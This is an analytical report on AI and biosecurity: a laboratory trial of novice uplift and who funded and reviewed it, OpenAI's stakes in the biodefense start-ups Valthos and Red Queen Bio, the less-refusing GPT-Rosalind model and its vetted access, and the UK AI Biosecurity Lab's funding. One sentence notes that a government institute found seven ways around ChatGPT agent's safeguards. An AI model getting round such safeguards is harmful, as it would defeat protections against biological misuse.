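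Novices also have trouble getting good answers from a model, even when it can give them. Experts write most test questions and use precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know which detail matters or notice that an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often outscored novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI group's confidence that the models were helping fell over the eight weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

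Scoring widens the gap further, because a model gets credit for each test question it answers correctly, while a novice who does 60% of a procedure correctly usually has no usable result.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) took the opposing view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which gave examples of models' answers and concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial doesn't refute this, since its participants had no such motive and only eight weeks. But it is a good reason not to infer from a model's best answers what a beginner would achieve with them.

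### Newer models

No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues said such trials were still to come. They expect the trials to find more uplift, because 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back and handle badly worded questions better. The forecasters were more cautious, predicting after they saw the 2025 results that 7% of an AI group would finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, about one more person out of 77.

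Tests of how models handle ordinary laboratory work suggest that the gap has not closed. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge. The benchmark is a start-up's own, and it treats what the laboratory did as the correct answer, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. OpenAI has since published its own test, and acknowledges in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that existing benchmarks may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work.

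One obstacle to repeating the trial is the time it takes. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, reports that four people worked on it for over a year and that developers launched four frontier models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading set of biology test questions cost, so METR considers skilled staff a bigger bottleneck than money. It proposes running trials about every six months to check the cheaper tests that companies use in between. That schedule would work only if a company could still tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do for an open-weight model.

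*Five Things (June 5, 2026)* describes a cheaper supplement, in which researchers would record in detail where participants succeeded and failed, and match those points to test questions they could give to every new model. Rodriguez and colleagues have in effect tried part of this with the 2025 transcripts. The method can show that a new model avoids an old mistake, but not whether novices using it would fail at something else.

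### Who paid, and who could publish

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, were funding a large laboratory study of whether AI helps novices. It didn't name Active Site, but this is almost certainly the same trial, because the design matches and Hong and colleagues thank the Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation for grants. They don't give the size of each grant.

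Hong and colleagues write that the funders advised on parts of the trial's design but had no authority over how it was designed or run. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also helped with design and operations. Some of that help may have been hard to do without, since the researchers needed models with their filters off.

The funders' most formal role was in publication. A ten-person advisory board, including one representative each from the Forum and Sentinel Bio, assessed whether the results were too dangerous to publish and had to authorize the paper. The Forum's announcement had promised review by an "independent advisory board" and said this review would determine whether and when the results came out. A board with representatives of two funders is not fully independent of them. Hong and colleagues don't explain how the board reached its decision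 or whether a single member could have blocked it.

Such a board makes sense because a detailed account of how novices succeeded could help people who intend harm. But the board could also withhold findings because they are embarrassing, and outsiders might never learn the real reason. In this case, the paper came out six months after the trial ended and described its limitations at length.

Other features of the trial made it hard for anyone to bias the result. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from. The team lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial ended, but before learning who had used AI. It has also published its analysis code.

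In a one-sentence declaration, the authors report no competing interests. This is defensible, since they list the grants separately and no author lists an AI developer as an employer. But anyone who read only the declaration would not learn that an industry body had helped pay for the work. Active Site also wants to repeat the trial and has invited funders to get in touch, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the industry.

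### What a developer might want from the result

The sponsor's preferred result is less obvious here than in drug research, where sponsored trials tend to favor the sponsor's product. A finding of no uplift would help a developer that wants to loosen its filters or resist regulation, and would make it harder to blame the company after an attack.

A finding of large uplift would also have benefited the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted stricter biological safeguards before the trial ended, and such a finding would have vindicated that decision, made their models look powerful, and strengthened the case for restricting competing open-weight models. It could also have helped the biodefense start-ups in which OpenAI owns shares. The motives for wanting a finding of little uplift are probably stronger, because developers earn far more from selling models than they could from these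 benefits.

There is no sign that anyone aimed for an unclear result, although such a result leaves decisions with the companies. The researchers recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected, and independent forecasters made the same mistake as the researchers about how many novices would succeed.

The Forum's other grants are also evidence against the idea that it funds research to get reassuring results. Its AI Safety Fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which produced some of the most alarming results in the field, and paid for a collection of about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025), a later group of 11 recipients got more than $5 million for work on biology, cybersecurity and other subjects.

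A funder can influence research more easily by choosing the question than by changing the results. The trial measured help for novices, the only kind of help that the Forum found all companies agreed on measuring. The Forum's AI-Bio Workstream also develops common thresholds for biological risk, so the Forum both helps to decide how much uplift matters and pays to measure it. Nobody appears to have run a comparable laboratory trial with experts, although Anthropic found the question of expert help much harder to settle for its 2026 models. METR sets out an innocent explanation, which is that expert teams are harder to recruit and success at something new is harder to define.

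METR suggests that AI companies could pool their money for future trials, or that government AI institutes could run them. Pooling would make researchers less dependent on any one company, but all the contributors would still have models to sell. A government institute would have no models to sell, though its government might well want the national AI industry to succeed.

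## OpenAI's investments in Valthos and Red Queen Bio

In autumn 2025, OpenAI invested in two young biodefense companies. Valthos makes software for detecting and responding to biological threats, and Red Queen Bio designs antibody drugs. OpenAI has also worked with Red Queen Bio to test what OpenAI's models can do in a laboratory, and did not mention its investment when it published the results.

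### The two deals

| | Valthos | Red Queen Bio |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 24, 2025 | November 2025 |
| Money raised | $30 million from all investors together | $15 million seed round; $36 million in all by September 2026 |
| Investor on OpenAI's side | OpenAI Startup Fund | OpenAI |
| Other named investors | Founders Fund, Lux Capital | Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years, Halcyon Futures (seed round) |
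| OpenAI's contribution and ownership share | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Board seat or other special rights | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

OpenAI was one of three investors that together led Valthos's $30 million round, according to Built In's *Valthos Secures $30M Seed Funding for AI Biodefense Systems* (2025). Some later reports wrongly credit OpenAI with the whole amount. A headline like *OpenAI backs biosecurity startup Valthos with $30 million funding* (2025) makes that mistake easy, although the article names all three investors. Lux Capital may have had the largest role in creating the company. One of its partners called Valthos a Lux "incubation", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats*, and co-founder Tess van Stekelenburg came from Lux.

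Valthos named the OpenAI Startup Fund as its investor, but Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, spoke of the deal as OpenAI's own. MedPath reported that he called it the first biosecurity investment OpenAI had considered. Venture funds usually invest money from outside partners, so if the fund made the investment, OpenAI itself might receive only part of any gain from Valthos.

OpenAI seems to have invested in Red Queen Bio directly rather than through its Startup Fund. TechInformed names OpenAI as the lead investor in Red Queen Bio and the Startup Fund as the investor in Valthos. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised Red Queen Bio, also names OpenAI. Announcements often don't distinguish between a company and its fund, but members of OpenAI's board reviewed this deal, which also suggests the company invested its own money.

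A lead investor normally negotiates the terms of a round and often contributes the most. If the four named investors supplied the whole $15 million and OpenAI contributed the most, it invested at least $3.75 million. Citing a Wall Street Journal article, Constantin (2026) reports in *Red Queen Bio is using AI to design antibodies for future viruses* that the company had raised another $21 million by September 2026, but she does not name the investors. OpenAI's share of the company could therefore have grown or shrunk since the seed round.

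Board seats and information rights matter because, according to Goodwin, Red Queen Bio works with "frontier labs", in the plural. A rival of OpenAI that asked Red Queen Bio to look for biological risks in an unreleased model would want to know whether OpenAI could see the findings. In announcing the company, co-founder Hannu Rajaniemi promised governance that would put its mission ahead of any single partnership. Red Queen Bio is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit, but a rival could not tell from this or from Rajaniemi's promise what OpenAI can see.

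#### Shares for OpenAI's leaders

Rajaniemi and his co-founder, Nikolai Eroshenko, spun Red Queen Bio out of HelixNano, a biotech company that develops mRNA medicines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Nicole Seligman, an OpenAI board member, had already invested in HelixNano. The Reuters reporter Seetharaman writes in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* that they were to receive shares in Red Queen Bio as part of the transaction. Kwon had an indirect stake, which OpenAI valued at less than $2,500, through the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Seetharaman gives no value for Altman's and Seligman's stakes.

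OpenAI's investment could therefore raise the value of shares its own leaders held. An OpenAI spokesperson told Seetharaman that the executives took no part in approving the investment, and that the chief compliance officer and board members without a conflict reviewed and approved it. This is the standard remedy and is probably sufficient for the purchase itself. The directors were a more independent check than the compliance officer, who works for a company that Altman runs.

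The remedy does not cover later decisions. Altman, as chief executive, and Seligman, as a board member, both have a role in decisions under the Preparedness Framework, so they may have to judge a danger while owning shares in a company that sells protection against it. Their stakes are probably far too small to affect a decision about a major model, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing what the shares are worth. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the two recuse themselves when Red Queen Bio's work is relevant to a safety decision.

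### What the companies do

Valthos had nine employees when it announced its funding. Its chief executive, Kathleen McMahon, previously ran the life sciences business of Palantir, which sells data software to governments and companies. Valthos is building an early-warning system that combines biological data from air, wastewater and other sources, according to GMX's *OpenAI invests in new AI startup to prevent terrorist bio-attacks* (2025). Its software is also meant to quickly work out what a genetic sequence does and then adapt existing medicines to it.

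If wastewater contained a virus whose slightly altered surface stopped an existing antibody drug from attaching, software of this kind would ideally detect the unusual sequence, predict that the drug will fail and propose a version that should work. MedPath reported that Valthos claims its technology could cut the time between identifying a threat and developing a response from months to hours. That can only refer to designing the drug, because someone still has to make it, test it in people and distribute it. Valthos plans to rely on pharmaceutical companies for manufacturing and distribution. There seems to be no public test of how well the software works.

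Red Queen Bio wants to have drugs ready before an attack. It makes antibodies, proteins that attach to a virus and can stop it from entering cells. An antibody drug can start working soon after a patient receives it, whereas a vaccine needs time to train the immune system. But antibodies are usually expensive, and patients may need large doses.

The company tries to solve this by making antibodies that bind very tightly. AI models generate designs, cells in the laboratory produce them, and scientists measure how well they stick to the viral target. The models then use the results to generate better versions. If a tighter antibody worked at a tenth of the dose, the same factory could supply ten times as many people. Tight binding is only a partial guide to a drug's value, because an antibody that binds well can still cause side effects or fail to protect patients.

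Some of Red Queen Bio's data comes from mice engineered to produce human-like antibodies. AbTherx (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was giving the company access to these mice. Red Queen Bio chooses the viral targets and may develop and sell the resulting drugs, while AbTherx gets research payments and may later get a share of sales. The two companies said they had produced usable data in less than three months.

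Red Queen Bio is starting with bird flu and other influenza viruses, and it plans its first clinical trials for 2027. It wants to cover coronaviruses, Ebola-like viruses and relatives of smallpox later. Influenza is a sensible start because a useful drug would have patients even if nobody used AI to make a weapon. But an attacker who designed a new virus might change the part that an antibody recognizes. Stockpiled drugs would then fail, and the company's value would depend on how fast it could redesign them.

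### Kwon's argument for more technology

Kwon told Seetharaman that OpenAI wants to make the whole "ecosystem" more resilient and that "more technology" is one of the best ways to mitigate risk. He added that OpenAI would consider backing other start-ups that work on similar problems.

The best argument for this view is that OpenAI's filters apply only to OpenAI's models, so even perfect filters would not stop an attacker who uses another company's open-weight model or no AI at all. A good detector or drug works wherever the threat came from, and it also helps in natural outbreaks, which are certain to happen.

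The main weakness of these investments is timing. OpenAI began treating a released product as High in biology in July 2025, and Red Queen Bio will not start testing a drug in people until 2027. The public is exposed to any added danger in the meantime, so biodefense can't yet replace safeguards on the models. Constantin reported that Olivia Scharfman of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that attackers can take as long as they like to develop a weapon, while defenders don't have years to design a countermeasure. This is a good reason to start early, as Red Queen Bio has, but also not to assume that defenders will keep up.

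"More technology" can also mean either better antibodies and sensors, which reduce risk, or more capable general models, which may raise it. Rajaniemi doubts that the two can be separated, arguing that purely defensive tools will fall behind unless companies build them on the most advanced general models. Red Queen Bio's methods depend on such models. He may be right about drug design, but the argument also suits OpenAI, because it gives the company a reason to keep building the models that create part of the danger.

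Kwon's case also doesn't explain why OpenAI should own shares. OpenAI could have paid for the same science with a grant or a contract to buy antibodies. But selling shares gives a start-up cash that isn't tied to one project, and a well-known lead investor can attract others. Three other investors joined OpenAI in Red Queen Bio's seed round, though they might have invested anyway.

### Profiting from a danger it helps create

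The obvious objection to these investments is that OpenAI sells models that may help people make biological weapons and now also stands to earn money from protection against them. To explain why the world needs its product, Valthos wrote in its announcement that "leaders in AI" had identified biological weapons as one of the largest threats of our time. OpenAI is among the companies that issue such warnings, so its statements about risk can help sell a product in which it has a financial interest.

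McMahon also worries about AI helping a novice. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Backs a New Venture Trying to Thwart AI Bio-Attacks* reproduces the opening of a news report, which says the prospect of a terrorist with little training using AI to engineer a "supervirus" keeps her up at night. The laboratory trial of novices suggests that this was well beyond what the models of mid-2025 could help a novice do. Valthos would still be useful against natural outbreaks and expert attackers, but its announcement relied mainly on the AI threat.

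Rajaniemi argues that spending on defense must grow along with AI, and that government budgets can't grow that fast. He therefore wants governments to create market incentives, as they have in other safety-critical industries. Red Queen Bio is discussing this with policymakers in the United States and abroad. The company is also borrowing ideas from catastrophe insurance and working with AI developers to find a business model.

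Whether OpenAI's stake in Red Queen Bio is troubling depends a good deal on which business model the company chooses. If AI developers had to pay for defenses in proportion to the danger of their models, OpenAI would be paying for some of the harm it risks causing, and its shares would return only part of that money. If governments bought the antibodies, taxpayers would cover the cost and OpenAI would share in the profit. Valthos is already closer to the second arrangement, since it builds tools for government and life sciences experts.

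If Red Queen Bio's income rises with the danger from AI, its investors gain when models become more dangerous, or when customers believe that they have. The idea is attractive for the same reason, because money for defense would arrive when the need was greatest. But a company that sells countermeasures could also make a great deal from an outbreak, unlike a fire insurer, which can earn more as risk rises but loses money when a fire happens.

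Having paid for defenses, OpenAI's executives may find it easier to believe that society can cope with the next model. The investments also give them something to point to when critics ask what they are doing about the risk. This influence doesn't depend on the investments making money, and it is more plausible than OpenAI making its models more dangerous in order to help two start-ups. That is very unlikely, because the sums invested are tiny compared with OpenAI's revenue and an attack traced to ChatGPT could ruin the company.

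### Could the defenders create new hazards?

Red Queen Bio plans to map the biological threats that AI makes possible and prepare drugs against them. This requires its staff to consider what an attacker could make, which may produce knowledge that an attacker would want. When the company launched, some critics feared that it would do gain-of-function research, experiments that give a virus or other organism new abilities, such as spreading more easily. They offered no evidence that it did. They also asked whether AI models would control equipment capable of making viruses, and complained that they got no clear answers. Other readers found the founders' replies reassuring.

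Red Queen Bio has since clarified that it never conducts "dangerous" gain-of-function research and never makes or isolates dangerous pathogens, Constantin reported. The second promise is more useful because the company itself decides which gain-of-function work counts as dangerous, whereas it is much harder to argue about whether someone has made a dangerous pathogen. The second promise also fits the company's methods, because scientists can develop an antibody against a single viral protein without handling the whole virus.

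These promises cover little of the work done on a computer. The company could keep every dangerous pathogen out of its laboratory and still store a list of the most worrying designs that records which ones current drugs would not stop. That list, if stolen, could do more harm than a stolen antibody. Software that finds an antibody's weak points to fix them could also show an attacker where they are. The same concern applies to Valthos, which needs to know what makes a sequence dangerous so that it can detect dangerous sequences.

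None of this is a reason for the companies to stop. Government laboratories have faced the same problem for decades, and refusing to study threats would leave defenders unprepared. Outsiders could reasonably ask Red Queen Bio to describe how it protects its threat assessments, who outside the company reviews risky projects, and what its AI systems can do without human approval. Its promises are plausible, but the public has to take them on trust because the company doesn't appear to have published any of these details.

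### The laboratory study of December 2025

About a month after announcing the investment, OpenAI published a study it had carried out with Red Queen Bio. *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes Red Queen Bio as "a biosecurity start-up". It doesn't mention that OpenAI had led the start-up's seed round or that OpenAI's chief executive was to receive shares in it.

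The study used harmless materials to test whether GPT-5 could improve molecular cloning, a routine way of copying DNA in bacteria. In each of five rounds, the model proposed several changes to one stage of the procedure. Scientists tried them and gave it the results, but no guidance beyond answers to its clarifying questions. In a separate round, GPT-5 suggested changes to another stage. The best changes from both stages together produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA.

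In its introduction, OpenAI credits the whole gain to "a novel mechanism". But its results show that this mechanism, the most original part of the work, improved efficiency by a factor of only 2.6. A simple change in the other stage accounted for a factor of 36, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier researchers had reported an approach conceptually similar to that change. OpenAI doesn't expect the new mechanism to compete with the standard method for most purposes. It repeated the final experiments three times, which makes the improvement fairly credible for this setup, but it reports no comparison with scientists given the same task.

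The people involved described the result more carefully than the introduction did. In Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), OpenAI's Miles Wang said it was "not a foundational breakthrough" but considered it a new improvement. Eroshenko said he had seen "some glimpses of creativity". The article warns about hype in the AI industry but doesn't mention that OpenAI had invested in Eroshenko's company, so his praise reads like an outside scientist's.

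The study did not mention OpenAI's investment, which was already public because Reuters had covered it in detail the month before. A single sentence would have informed readers who had missed the coverage. The omission matters more because both companies stood to benefit from an impressive result, which made GPT-5 look valuable to biologists and supported Red Queen Bio's claim that AI is advancing so fast in biology that the world needs new defenses. There is no sign that either company altered the data, and OpenAI reported several unflattering details, including that many early gains shrank when the scientists repeated the experiments. Still, a disinterested partner might have noticed that the introduction was overstated.

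#### When the investee tests its investor's models

OpenAI presented the study as a demonstration of useful science and said the results would also inform its biosecurity risk assessments and the development of safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. This meant that a company OpenAI partly owns was supplying evidence about the danger of OpenAI's models.

This arrangement began before the investment. Kwon told Seetharaman that HelixNano had worked with OpenAI to create tests for biological risk, and Altman and Seligman were investors in HelixNano before the Red Queen Bio deal. It is unclear which tests HelixNano helped create or how much weight OpenAI gave them.

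The cloning study probably had little effect on GPT-5's safety rating. OpenAI had already treated the model as High in August 2025, and the experiment used trained scientists, so it provides little evidence about novices. The study is more relevant to the part of the Critical threshold that covers models using laboratory equipment without human help. For the study, Red Queen Bio and the company Robot on Rails built a robot that could follow a cloning procedure written in plain English. The robot achieved 89% of the relative improvement that humans got from one of GPT-5's early suggestions, but it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies.

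A robot that performs one harmless procedure poorly is very far from Critical. But if OpenAI and Red Queen Bio continue this work, they may one day produce evidence that a model is approaching that level. The incentives would then be different from those in December. Because a Critical rating can halt development, the finding Red Queen Bio would have to report could cost OpenAI a great deal of money. Red Queen Bio might benefit commercially from giving the warning, but it might also hesitate to anger a shareholder that provides access to models and perhaps future funding. It is hard to predict which motive would be stronger.

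The conflict of interest is manageable as long as Red Queen Bio is only one of several testers. OpenAI has also used SecureBio, Signature Science and the UK AI Security Institute, and a biased result from one tester would be less likely to decide a rating if the others tested the same model. Red Queen Bio is also one of the few groups that combine laboratory experience with close access to frontier models. OpenAI could keep using that expertise to design experiments, but have the experiments run and the results judged by a laboratory in which neither OpenAI nor its leaders hold shares.

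## Free model access for biodefense: Rosalind Biodefense and the UK AI Biosecurity Lab

OpenAI also supports biodefense groups in which it owns no shares. In May 2026, it began offering some of them free use of GPT-Rosalind, a biology model that it withholds from the general public. In October, it promised Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab £100 million in non-cash support, made up of computing power and prepaid model credits. Anthropic promised the lab up to £100 million, also non-cash, in credits, model access and technical support.

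### A model that refuses less

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind on April 16, 2026, as a commercial product mainly for drug discovery and other biological research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names the drug makers Amgen and Moderna among the model's customers. In one test at launch, the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics had the model predict how unpublished RNA sequences would behave. The best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts, but a scientist who doesn't yet know the answer can't tell which attempt is best.

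In June, OpenAI released a version of GPT-Rosalind built on GPT-5.5, its general-purpose model at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports mostly small gains over GPT-5.5 on the company's own benchmarks. Scores rose from 25.1% to 27.5% in medicinal chemistry, from 20.4% to 21.6% in genomics, and from 55.8% to 63.2% on questions about real laboratory protocols.

The more important difference is that OpenAI trained the model "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries", according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), although the model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. GPT-Rosalind also lacks the automated monitors that can block unsafe answers in real time on OpenAI's widely available models, so the main safeguard is OpenAI's choice of customers.

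Such a model is useful to defenders because a public model may refuse questions they have to ask, such as what a suspicious sequence in a DNA order could do. The benchmark gains are mostly small, so fewer refusals probably matter more to these users than the model's extra skill.

OpenAI rated the June version High for biology and chemistry but not Critical. The model scored below GPT-5.5 on a virology test, and OpenAI had not specifically trained it on virology or on creating biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a High model but leaves the choice largely to OpenAI, so the group could accept vetting in place of the real-time filters used for ChatGPT agent.

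### How organizations get access

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on May 29 with separate tracks for developers and governments. On the developer track, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI pays for groups that build defensive tools to use GPT-Rosalind, and helps them launch those tools. On the government track, selected agencies in the United States and allied countries can use the model for approved public health and biodefense work. OpenAI has promised sponsored access only to developers, so agencies may have to pay.

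On the application form, OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, developers describe what they plan to do, what it will cost and how they will share the results. OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan to maximize public benefit and sharing. It reviews applications as they arrive and doesn't give detailed feedback on those it turns down.

The system card describes how OpenAI vets applicants for the model in general. OpenAI considers whether an organization has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, proper oversight of its research, and the ability to control who uses the model. It also verifies the identity of applicants outside government. Approved customers must limit the model to staff who need it and take precautions against insiders. OpenAI then looks for signs of misuse, with specialist review "where available", and can restrict or revoke access.

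How closely OpenAI can monitor use of its models depends on its arrangement with each customer. A defense agency may not want a company to read its questions about a secret threat, and OpenAI promises its government partners strong data protection. This protection is sensible, but it could make an insider who misuses a model harder to notice at the agencies that do the most sensitive work.

### What the first partners plan to do

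OpenAI named several early partners, whose projects range from preventing attacks to developing drugs and vaccines.

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity is testing GPT-Rosalind in a system that screens DNA orders. Conventional screening compares an order with known dangerous sequences. Fourth Eon tries to predict what a sequence would do, which could also catch new designs.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is examining whether AI tools can help its scientists choose better candidates for medical countermeasures and connect computer simulations with experimental results.
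- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to build the model into its protein-engineering software. The aim is to screen altered enzymes faster, both for use in drugs and to understand emerging threats.
- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has access for its 100 Days Mission, an effort to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. OpenAI said this work included the Ebola outbreak then under way.

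These were plans when OpenAI announced them. A useful result from Fourth Eon, for example, would be how many disguised dangerous orders its system catches with and without GPT-Rosalind, and how many harmless orders it wrongly flags.

OpenAI's best laboratory evidence at about that time came from another model, GPT-5. In February, OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that an automated laboratory driven by the model had cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by about 40%. The trade publication R&D World called this OpenAI's most concrete public laboratory result to date, but noted that the figure measures the whole setup, including the automation and the people who prepared the samples. The result is evidence that AI can make some laboratory work cheaper, but it does not show that GPT-Rosalind has improved a defense against disease.

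Faster research also shortens only part of the response to an outbreak. If a countermeasure took 12 months to reach patients and scientists spent two of those months designing it, halving the design time would save one month. OpenAI acknowledges in its June plan that progress depends on laboratories, factories and clinics. Free use of a model can't replace the US federal preparedness agency's program for hospitals. R&D World reported that a US budget request would cut $356 million from the agency and eliminate that program, while sparing work on countermeasures.

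### The June plan: five actions and few checkable promises

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published on June 4, presents Rosalind Biodefense as the start of a longer effort. The plan lists five actions, but most are too general for anyone to check later whether OpenAI carried them out.

| Action | What outsiders could check | What is only a statement of intent |
|---|---|---|
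| Give defenders trusted access | Whether the developer and government programs are running | Expanding access, with no target number or date |
| Speed up medical countermeasures | Nothing specific | Helping partners move faster from research questions to usable drugs and vaccines |
| Build early-warning systems | Nothing specific | Supporting work such as metagenomic sequencing and the detection of unusual patterns in health data |
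| Strengthen diagnostics, preparedness and response | Nothing specific | Supporting expert teams, perhaps by testing AI tools in emergency exercises |
| Measure impact, risk and resilience | Whether OpenAI publishes findings and keeps giving outside evaluators access | Developing shared benchmarks and measuring real-world effects |

OpenAI promises to publish findings, but only where this helps the public and creates no "information hazards", meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm. An exception is necessary in biology, but this one is large, and OpenAI decides when it applies. The plan also sets no date for a first report.

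OpenAI writes that its work should be judged by outcomes such as earlier warnings and more effective countermeasures. That is the right standard, but applying it requires figures for how fast those things happen today and how much improvement OpenAI expects, and the plan contains neither.

The plan assigns much of the expensive work to governments, which could fund places to test the tools, pay for manufacturing capacity and modernize their purchasing rules, among other things. Easier purchasing would help agencies that struggle to buy new technology and would also help OpenAI sell to them.

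#### The limit on gain-of-function research

The plan's clearest limit, given in a footnote, is that approved users may not design, plan, carry out or troubleshoot "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning the kind that could have serious consequences for society. OpenAI uses the definition in Executive Order 14292, a 2025 US order, or in whatever US government framework succeeds it.

OpenAI rules out dangerous gain-of-function research using the US government's definition, which is better than deciding for itself what counts as dangerous, as Red Queen Bio does. But OpenAI's limit would loosen automatically if the government narrowed its definition. The UK AI Biosecurity Lab will get OpenAI's models through Rosalind Biodefense, so US policy would presumably limit its work too.

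Enforcement is another weakness. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind to refuse malicious requests, but a well-meaning scientist could plan a banned experiment. The model might well help, and OpenAI would have to notice the violation afterwards.

#### How the plan uses the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI claims that the Preparedness Framework guides its safeguards and evaluations in this area. That is accurate, since the GPT-Rosalind system card from the day before applies the framework's thresholds. OpenAI also claims that the plan "applies that same approach" to making society more resilient, which is overstated. The framework requires OpenAI to act when a model reaches a certain level of danger, but nothing in the plan requires it to contribute more to biodefense as its models become more dangerous, even if it rates one Critical in biology.

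### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The UK government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab on October 24, 2026. *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the government's July update on the strategy's implementation, states that biological risks regularly top the country's official list of national risks. The lab will begin by working to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The Cabinet Office's announcement sets out what each participant will contribute.

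| Contributor | Stated value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Public funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Compute and model credits, with trusted access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, trusted access and dedicated technical support |
| Google DeepMind | None given | Research collaboration, and possibly access to Gemini and specialized science models |
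| Basecamp Research, a British company | None given | Access to its AI models for biology, and technical expertise |

Google DeepMind, which has had its own bioresilience program since July, made the weakest promise. The government says only that the company "will look to provide" access to its models. Anthropic promised "up to" £100 million, so it could give much less and still keep its word. That total includes technical support as well as credits.

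The lab will be an independent non-profit, and the government wants philanthropists to help fund it. A scientific advisory committee will include people from universities, industry and non-profit groups. The government has not yet said whether employees of the companies that supply the lab may join the committee.

According to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, the lab is part of a £165 million biosecurity initiative, and the other £65 million is for countermeasures against pathogens. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that the government did not name a director, a location or a starting date. The government also did not specify the period over which it would spend its £100 million. No appointment or opening date seems to have followed in November. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the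 lab would also make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government describes the lab's purpose more narrowly, and the UK AI Security Institute is already responsible for testing AI models for such dangers.

### What £200 million in credits is worth

The government describes the lab as backed by "up to £300mn", a figure that combines its own money with the companies' contributions. It does not explain how it valued the credits, but it most likely counted what the companies would charge a customer for the same use.

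A developer can usually serve a customer for less than it charges. If £100 worth of model use cost OpenAI £50 in computing power and electricity, £100 million in credits would cost it £50 million. The saving disappears if the company has no computing power to spare, because each free request would then displace a paid one. Credits the lab never uses cost the companies almost nothing.

Even at full price, the companies can easily afford these contributions. Anthropic's share is worth at most about $134 million, or about 1% of its operating expenses last year, which CNA put at more than $12 billion.

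The value of the credits to the lab depends on what it would otherwise have bought. If it had planned to spend £20 million of its own money on AI models, the credits would free that money for salaries and equipment. The remaining £180 million in credits would buy extra model use, which could be worth far less to the lab than its price. With £180 million in cash, the lab could also hire virologists, buy sequencing machines or pay hospitals to collect samples.

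The credits may also be more than the lab can sensibly use. If it employed 100 researchers and spread £200 million over five years, each would have £400,000 a year to spend on models. Researchers would struggle to spend that much by asking models questions, although automated systems that analyze sequencing data around the clock could use a lot. OpenAI's contribution includes compute, which is more flexible than model credits if the terms let the lab train its own models.

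The sellers set the prices, so credits with a fixed value in pounds buy less if a company raises its prices and more if it lowers them. OpenAI began charging published prices for GPT-Rosalind on October 5, less than three weeks before the British announcement. The announcement also leaves out when the credits expire and whether they cover future models, which the lab needs to know.

Trusted access is worth something beyond its price, because a customer also needs the developer's approval. But OpenAI already sells GPT-Rosalind to eligible organizations around the world, and a government-backed biosecurity lab would very probably have qualified to buy it. The access is worth more if "most capable relevant models" includes models that OpenAI doesn't sell.

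The lab is therefore better understood as a £100 million project with a large supply of free software, which may still be a good deal. AI companies now commonly contribute credits, and Stan notes that the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing power to British AI safety research earlier the same month.

### When governments depend on companies they test

Britain also tests the models of the companies that supply the lab. The UK AI Security Institute, which found seven ways around ChatGPT agent's safeguards, will receive an extra £120 million from the same spending package. In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (the headline should say pounds), Reid (2026) calls the institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models. Reid adds that Britain wants to be an "honest broker" in monitoring and regulating AI.

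The institute and the lab are separate organizations, which is a real protection. The credits don't pay the institute's staff, and its evaluators lose nothing if a company stops supplying the lab. The conflict of interest affects the government, which funds both. If the institute reported a serious weakness in Claude while the lab was using Claude to track an outbreak, ministers would have a reason to handle the matter quietly, even if Anthropic made no threats.

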